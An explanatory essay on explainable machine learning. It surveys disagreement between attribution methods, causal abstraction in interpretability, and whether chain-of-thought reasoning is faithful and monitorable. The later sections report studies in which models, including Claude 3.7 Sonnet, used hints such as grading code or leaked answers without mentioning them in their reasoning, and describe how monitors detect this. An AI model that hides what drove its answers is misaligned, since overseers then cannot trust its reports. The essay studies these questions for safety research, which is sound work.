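Many people who use attributions compare the results of several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

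Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only features that both explanations put in the same position. They compared six methods, including SHAP, on four data sets.

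| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS records, 7 features | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants |
| News articles, top 11 words | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Images divided into regions | SHAP and a similar method, LIME, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Images as single pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

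Some of this disagreement is expected. For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ on feature $i$, a slope method gives $\beta_i$, while marginal SHAP gives $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $x_i$ is the person's value for the feature and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. A feature with a large weight can therefore have a SHAP value of zero if the person's value is average. Both numbers are correct, so low agreement doesn't show that any method is wrong.

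But users rarely choose a method because it fits their question. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. In 86% of responses about how they settle such conflicts, people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that little has changed. Of their 34 respondents, 24 used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. About half of all respondents picked a method because it was easy to use, compared with 29% who cited rigorous research.

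### Recent repairs and limits

Some researchers keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides among features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give no credit to a feature that determines the output and some credit to an irrelevant one. This happens in a small model with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 4 if the second is 0 and 0 if the second is 1.

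Suppose both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, yet its Shapley value is zero. Learning it before the second feature lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, learning it after the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the two effects cancel. The second feature's Shapley value is therefore the entire change of −0.5, although it makes no difference once the first is known. The conditional and marginal methods give the same result because the features are independent.

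*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such failures entirely to the choice of $v$. It proposes a replacement that scores a group of features by whether fixing them guarantees the output, which would give the first feature all the credit here. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) develops these corrected scores, which are zero for all irrelevant features and no others. The scores identify which features matter, but they no longer divide up the prediction itself, so an insurer couldn't use them to say that a sports car accounts for $30.

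Another limit comes from additivity. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that very different functions $v$ can have identical Shapley values, even when the best order in which to add the features differs. In the insurance example, if youth alone added $25 and the car alone $35, with the total still $50, the shares would again be $20 and $30. They would be the same even though the two features made each other worse in the original model and overlap in this one.

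*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when two features carry nearly the same information. Training a model twice may produce one version that relies mostly on the first feature and an equally good version that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them. A stable ranking must be wrong about at least one version, and a ranking that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. The paper compares this result to the fairness theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg. In 68% of 77 public data sets, the feature with the highest SHAP value changed from one model to another. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if its decision stayed the same.

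### A precise answer to a particular question

*The Attribution Impossibility* says its result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that each version of Shapley values is meaningful in its proper context. Once someone has chosen how to remove features, a feature's Shapley value has a precise meaning. It is the part of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction that the feature accounts for, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

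This is a good reply to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, and some people do want to divide up a gap. An insurer, for example, might want to break a premium into parts that add up to the bill. But accepting the reply means giving up much of the axioms' appeal, which was that they seemed to identify the right explanation for everybody. Kumar and colleagues doubt that many people ask why a prediction differs from the average. The average may not even be a possible output, as in the model with identical features, which outputs only 0 or 1 but averages 1/2.

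A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Counterfactual explanations, which Kumar and colleagues trace to work by Wachter and others in 2017, address that question directly. If the model accepts anyone whose score $f$ reaches a threshold $t$, a counterfactual explanation is the solution to

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

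Here $x$ is the person's actual input, $x'$ is a changed version and $d$ measures the size of the change.

Suppose the insurer rejects drivers whose predicted cost is above $125, so the condition becomes $f(x') \le 125$. The young driver with the sports car has a predicted cost of $150. The insurer would accept her with an ordinary car, at $110, or an older driver with the sports car, at $120. Shapley values don't reliably predict these outcomes, since subtracting youth's share of $20 from $150 gives $130, which wrongly suggests that the insurer would reject the older driver.

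Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once on the changed input, but confirming that no smaller change would work requires a search. The definition also requires someone to decide which changes to allow and how to compare their sizes, such as whether changing cars is a bigger change than being several years older. Kumar and colleagues mention a version that considers only features a person can alter, which in this example means only the car.

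Some methods now combine Shapley values with counterfactuals. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference between an input and its counterfactual among the features that changed, so the comparison is with an outcome the person wants. *P²CE* (2026) speeds up the search for counterfactuals by using SHAP values to estimate which sets of changes could never reach the threshold.

A counterfactual also reveals less about the model than people may assume. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual does not help predict its other decisions unless the explanation also guarantees some stability for similar inputs. The driver knows that the insurer would have accepted her with one particular ordinary car. The explanation alone does not guarantee that the insurer will accept her if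 she buys a slightly different car or applies after her next birthday.

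## Interpretability of a model's internals: causal abstraction

An engineer can calculate Shapley values or search for a counterfactual without looking inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain a network's behaviour by the internal computations that lead to its output. They often conclude that a network "implements" a particular algorithm, such as adding two numbers and then adding a third. But a network is a long list of multiplications and additions, none of which is labelled "first sum", so researchers who disagree about which algorithm it implements need a way to resolve the disagreement.

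Philosophers had the same problem with brains. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early answers held that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. In "Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers argued for a stricter test, in which the parts of the system must also affect one another in the way the computation requires.

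Causal abstraction provides a way to test whether an algorithm describes a neural network's internal computation. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the method for neural networks in a series of papers from 2020 onwards, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the full theory.

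### Swapping a sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a network that takes three numbers and always returns their total. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a neuron called L3, and then adds the third number. On the input (1, 3, 5), the first two numbers add up to 4 and the total is 9. On (4, 5, 6), the first two add up to 9 and the total is 15.

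The researcher now replaces the 4 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second. The algorithm then gives 9 + 5 = 14. To test the network, she runs it on (4, 5, 6), records the value of L3, and runs it again on (1, 3, 5) while holding L3 at the recorded value. This is called an interchange intervention. An output of 14 supports her hypothesis. The table shows what would happen if L3 held something else.

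| What L3 holds | Output on (1, 3, 5) | Output on (4, 5, 6) | Output on (1, 3, 5) after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Second number plus third | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| The total | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 15 | 9 |

All four networks add perfectly, so no test of their ordinary outputs could tell them apart.

One swap can mislead, however. If the researcher had copied L3 from (2, 7, 6) instead, the algorithm would have predicted 2 + 7 + 5 = 14, and a network that adds the second and third numbers first would also have given 1 + 13 = 14. The definition therefore covers every pair of inputs. Let $V$ be a variable in the algorithm $A$, and let $L$ be the part of the network $N$ that supposedly plays the same role. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the condition is

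$$N(b;\ L \leftarrow L(s)) = A(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)) \quad \text{for all } b, s$$

The arrow means "takes the value it has on the other input". Causal abstraction is a stricter test than simulatability, which concerns only the outputs of the unaltered model.

Few real networks pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of tested pairs on which the two sides agree:

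$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[N(b_j;\ L \leftarrow L(s_j)) = A(b_j;\ V \leftarrow V(s_j))\right]$$

A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a very low IIA. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the network that adds the second and third numbers first would agree with the researcher's algorithm on only 6.7% of pairs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes that engineers also use the condition as a training goal. They perform swaps during training and correct the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. Explaining an existing network is harder because nobody knows in advance where to look for $V$.

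### Finding the variable

In the simplest version of the definition, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and a function computes the variable's value from that group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) still starts from this form of the definition. Trained networks are seldom organized this way, since they tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes.

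Suppose that the adding network has two neurons, one holding the first sum plus the third number and the other holding the first sum minus the third number. On (1, 3, 5) they hold 9 and −1, and on (4, 5, 6) they hold 15 and 3. Copying only one neuron's value from the second run into the first gives a total of 15 or 9 instead of 14, so the test fails. But the first sum is half the sum of the two neurons' values. If the researcher swaps that quantity and leaves the third number at 5, the neurons become 14 and 4 and the network outputs 14, which shows that it stores the first sum across both neurons.

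Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation before the test. In their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test on the network after some translation from a "suitable class". Distributed alignment search finds the translation by training it to make the swaps work. In one experiment, a small network classified whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, with "yes" as the correct answer if both pairs matched or both were mismatched. The researchers could not match groups of neurons to the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results. They found a match after rotating the space of neuron values, which is a simple linear translation.

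The definition leaves the choice of a suitable class to the researcher.

### When the mapping can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation may be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can, and that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input. It also assumes that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

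Roughly speaking, the translation can then identify the input from the layer's values, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and choose new values that make the network give the required answer. The swaps succeed perfectly, but we learn nothing from them about how the network reaches its answers without intervention.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear translations matched the algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the information was hard to reach there. Non-linear translations matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex translation reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network, while guessing would score about 50%.

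They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm used one internal variable to record the order of the names. Non-linear translations reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, whose parameters were still random. The translations also matched the algorithm, though less perfectly, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

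These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are a serious problem for anyone who treats a high IIA as proof, because a model with random parameters has no method for working out who received the mango.

When the researchers trained the translation on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, the IIA was low. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer translation fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, but linear translations came close only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear translations were tracking what the model had really learned, but say they cannot justify it formally.

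### 45,000 explanations of a small network

A different problem with simple mappings is that too many of them can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to list its possible circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed.

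Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the two results. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The algorithms always produce the same outputs, but their intermediate values differ, so at most one of them should describe any particular set of neurons.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual research strategies. In one, they started with two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that matched the intermediate values, and found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, some for each algorithm. In the other, they started with circuits and found 85 that worked perfectly. The neurons in these circuits could be consistently read as logic gates in 45,543 ways, an average of about 536 per circuit. Most of the explanations contradicted one another.

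As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first strategy and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

Such small networks may exaggerate the problem. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four cases, apart from some random noise the researchers added, so few observations could contradict a wrong explanation. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues could not count the explanations in a large language model, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

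Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If researchers want only to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. But an engineer who wants to remove one step from a network's computation needs to know which neurons to change, and explanations that locate the step in different places conflict on this.

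### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" raises similar difficulties. An internal feature is a pattern inside a network that supposedly stands for something, such as activity that appears whenever a text mentions dogs. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activity from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. In its basic form, training minimises

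$$\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_i z_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of neuron values, $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 and $z_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is active. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the most common topic in their 617 explainability papers, at 31%, was explanations based on concepts, a group that includes sparse autoencoders. Yet the formula does not determine which features a network has. Suppose that one neuron responds to red things and another to triangles, so a red triangle gives $h = (1, 1)$. Using the directions "red" and "triangle" together adds 2 to the activity sum, while a single direction halfway between them adds only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If the dictionary has room for a third entry, training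 will favour a separate feature for red triangles, even if the network never treats them as a special case. The list of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Training also starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same network may produce a different list.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the goal of sparse autoencoders as finding a causal abstraction of the network. Their training objective alone can't ensure this, since it has no term for how changing a feature affects the network's output.

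Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, define a feature as a variable in an algorithm, with an input side that determines when it is active and an output side that determines what it does. They show that a mapping, even a linear one, can join the input side of one thing to the output side of another, and they call the result a parasite feature.

For example, suppose a layer contains two numbers, $g$ and $n$. $g$ is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. $n$ controls the verb, which is "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" otherwise. For both "the man" and "the woman", $n$ is −1, so the verb is "is". A researcher can use a linear translation to describe the same layer by $g$ and the difference $n - g$, which is 0 for "the man". If she then copies $g = 1$ from "the woman" and keeps the difference at 0, $n$ becomes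 1 and the verb changes to "are". The subject's gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural, but only because of how she chose to describe the layer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The error is harmless there because nobody would believe that English-speaking models work this way. Their other case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had supposed that it stores a "carry the one" variable. If it does, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no one to carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

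Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping succeeded. The researchers then deleted the two directions it used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it could evidently add without them. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part, but it is still good evidence that a variable can pass the swap test without doing the job its name suggests.

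### Limiting the mapping

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using only linear maps that never make a vector longer. Such a limit rules out the mappings that matched algorithms to untrained language models.

Allowing only linear mappings can also rule out correct explanations. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A linear mapping cannot separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, whereas Sutter, Minder and colleagues thought there was already strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. If Sutter, Minder and colleagues are right, a researcher who uses only linear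 mappings will sometimes miss a variable that the network uses.

The work on parasite features weakens this remedy further. Rotations were much worse than the more flexible mapping at finding false features, so simplicity does help. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that even rotations can find them under stricter conditions. They conclude that matching an algorithm under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. Their account of what else is needed relies on two directions being "causally independent", which they admit is hard to define for a deep network. They offer two conditions that should usually establish this independence, which leaves part of the definition to judgement.

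### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted mappings but keep their definition. They think a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the algorithm is not a good explanation of the network. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do in untested situations.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the relations, she should do equally well when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the original explanation overstated her ability. They cite similar evidence from language models. Huang and others found that variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be asked the same question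 in Turkish lira.

This test would have caught the translation that failed on unfamiliar names, but it requires someone to decide how different the new cases should be from the original ones. The same translation did well on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those would have accepted it. As with Amsterdam's measure of fairness, success on one set of cases does not guarantee success on another.

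### Judging methods by what they achieve

A team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped searching for a complete explanation. Its leader, Neel Nanda, once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully, but had given up that hope by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks that researchers can score today.

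*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a small classifier on its internal activity, and trying something more elaborate only after those have failed. It still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check their findings.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this advice with Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, worked better there than complex methods. This is a single case, but it shows why new methods should be compared with simple ones. The approach also suits interpretability's more modest role in Google DeepMind's safety plans. *An Approach to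 Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability as one of several techniques that can strengthen other protections, such as human oversight and monitoring.

Scoring methods on tasks provides the signal of progress that Moshkovitz and colleagues say explainability lacks. But a method can succeed at a task without explaining anything. If the task is to make a model write "are" instead of "is", a parasite feature works well, and it would mislead only someone who wanted to know what the model does without intervention. Proxy tasks can also mislead. Buçinca and colleagues found that people's results on a simplified task did not predict their results on a real one.

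One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will matter. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a fair point about science in general, but it does little to help a team decide which of many possible theories to work on.

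As of late 2026, researchers are still pursuing all three responses and have not agreed on which mappings to allow. Moshkovitz and colleagues want clear definitions before more new methods, which seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's advice, but they also want researchers to test whether explanations help with particular tasks, such as finding errors in a model. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and largely exempt work that studies a network's internals for scientific understanding.

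## Faithfulness: whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Reading what a language model writes is much easier than tracing its internal computations. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that advises a bank, for example, might write that an applicant has missed two payments and then recommend rejecting her. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought (244 of 1,000) treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

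A model's written reasoning is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, but it is unclear exactly what it has to match. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and everything written so far, so the reasoning can help produce the answer, as notes on paper help someone do long division. But the network also does a huge calculation for every token, almost none of which appears in the text, and it may determine the answer from the question alone. Faithful reasoning could be defined as text that names everything that influenced the answer, contains the steps the answer depended on, or states a rule the model also follows in similar cases. Nobody has a record of the true reasoning to compare the text with, so every existing measure is a proxy, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under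 Optimization* (2026) acknowledges.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model rated a defendant as high risk may be worse off than one who reads none.

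Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that an explanation can help people without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn that highlighted punctuation means a mistake, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted to keep human ratings out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell which explanations were faithful would already understand the model.

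Researchers at the time usually judged an explanation method as either faithful or unfaithful, and a single counterexample was enough to fail it. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because an explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so some input will reveal what it leaves out. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or kind of input.

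Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is sensible, but the proposal left open how to measure the degree. Most later tests mark each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful and report the percentage that pass, but that percentage doesn't measure how much any one explanation leaves out.

### Three tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the study as testing a simple picture in which the question affects the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer is evidence against that picture.

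Another approach is to change the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced all of it with dots. Removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers to algebra word problems, but fewer than 10% on three sets of easier science questions. These tests measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, but they can't show that the reasoning is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues say that each test rules out only one way of being unfaithful.

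The remaining test is whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the model will do on related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. On yes-or-no questions, readers' predictions from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only about 80% of the time. More convincing explanations did not lead to better predictions, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction.

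A reader can often guess a model's answers without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $a$ is the reader's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as readers and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Every model's explanations improved the readers' predictions, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. But about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle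 of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### One question, different verdicts

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to lend to Ben, who has missed two payments and has $6,000 in savings. The model answers no. The bank asks again, adding that the branch manager likes Ben's application. This time the model writes, "Ben's savings would cover a year of repayments, so the missed payments matter less," and answers yes. Suppose also that the added comment about the manager caused the model to write that sentence, and that the sentence caused it to answer yes.

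| Test | What the researcher does | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Looks for the manager in the reasoning | The reasoning does not mention the manager | Unfaithful |
| Cutting | Deletes the sentence about savings | The answer changes to no | Faithful |
| Related question, with the remark | Cuts Ben's savings to $200, so a reader predicts no | The model says no | Faithful |
| Related question, without the remark | Asks about Cara, whose finances match Ben's, so a reader predicts yes | The model says no | Unfaithful |

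The sentence about savings was a step towards the answer, and the model took that step because of the manager's remark. The reasoning can be called faithful if that means showing the model's steps, but not if it means showing what caused them. The same test can give either result, depending on which related question the researcher picks.

Real models produce the same kind of disagreement. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test on three small language models, and the test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced that reasoning with dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the answers that changed had depended on the text. They also found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's influence to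 the answer, as Ben's savings did.

### Anthropic's hint experiment

The best-known figures come from the AI company Anthropic, which tested one of its own reasoning models in 2025. As Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of harder science questions. They asked each question with and without a clue pointing to a target answer $t$. If $a_u$ is the answer without the clue and $a_c$ the answer with it, the score is

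$$P(\text{reasoning names the clue as a cause} \mid a_u \ne t,\ a_c = t)$$

| Clue | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person, such as a Stanford professor, suggests the answer | 67% | 55% |
| The model appears to have given the answer earlier in the conversation | 2% | 0% |
| A visual pattern marks the correct answers | 39% | 11% |
| Data attached to the question include the answer | 20% | 6% |
| The prompt includes grading code that accepts only that answer | 0% | 0% |
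| A message gives the answer and says the model got it through unauthorised access | 52% | 42% |
| Average | 30% | 19% |

Anthropic concluded that reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to show that the model is safe. It added that a low faithfulness score means the model's account of its reasoning is incomplete, not that the model is deceptive.

The averages are less informative than the individual rows. They give equal weight to six clues whose rates range from 0% to 67%, so replacing the grading-code clue with a second professor clue would raise the average even if the model stayed the same. A model that is unsure of an answer may also switch to the target by chance, in which case it didn't use the clue and has no reason to mention it.

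The faithfulness score also depends on which classifier judges the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same outputs from a set of reasoning models, and one classed 69.7% as faithful and the other 82.6%. For hints in which a person suggests the answer, the two differed by 43 percentage points. The paper also cites a later Anthropic figure of 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. According to the paper, differences in questions, hints and classifiers make it difficult to compare studies.

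Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a few sentences can't list everything that went into an answer. To separate the two, they sampled each model's reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. For one model given a hint attributed to a professor, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this to suggest that the model had left the hint out for brevity.

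That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each attempt mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a user normally sees only one attempt. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in attached data or visual patterns. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is fair in principle, but an explanation that leaves out the manager doesn't help the bank find out whether managers sway the model.

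### When the model needs the text

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the objection further in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), which suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do without writing it down. All three of the Anthropic clues that METR tested were simple enough for models to understand without writing anything down. But if a clue takes several steps to decipher and the model needs the scratchpad to do it, some trace of that work should appear there.

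METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange that gave the answer to the maths problem as the solution to a brainteaser plus four.

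METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and that it then wondered about adding 7. This is unfaithful by Anthropic's standard because the model invented a source for the calculation, but faithful by METR's because the model wrote out every step from the clue to the answer, 23. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

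METR then tested whether a second model, OpenAI's o3, could detect when a clue had been used. o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but was not shown whether the prompt had contained a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that did not. Even when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning, it caught 99%. METR had replicated Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two findings are compatible. A model may rarely admit to using a clue and still make it obvious, for example by failing to solve a problem and then giving the right answer without explanation.

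This is good evidence that reasoning can still be useful when a model fails a hint test, but detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The runs with clues involved problems the model could not solve, and the runs without clues involved problems it sometimes could, so the detector may have partly been distinguishing hard problems from easier ones. Base rates also matter, as they did for COMPAS. If only one run in a thousand used a clue, a detector with these error rates would raise about 39 flags for every clue-using run it caught.

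### Monitorability

METR's detector only had to determine from the reasoning whether the model had done a particular thing, not whether the reasoning was a true account. Researchers now treat this as a separate property called monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a specified behaviour from the reasoning.

Several recent papers use a measure that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, which *OwlSight* (2026) sets out in full. Let $X = 1$ if the prompt contains a hint, $Y = 1$ if the model gives the hinted answer and $Z = 1$ if the monitor says that the hint influenced it. Some of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so the first step is to estimate the share that the hint caused:

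$$e = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0)}{P(Y=1 \mid X=1)}$$

The score multiplies the monitor's success at catching these answers by its success at avoiding false alarms:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(Z=1 \mid X=1, Y=1)}{e}\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{0}\,\text{TNR}_{1}}$$

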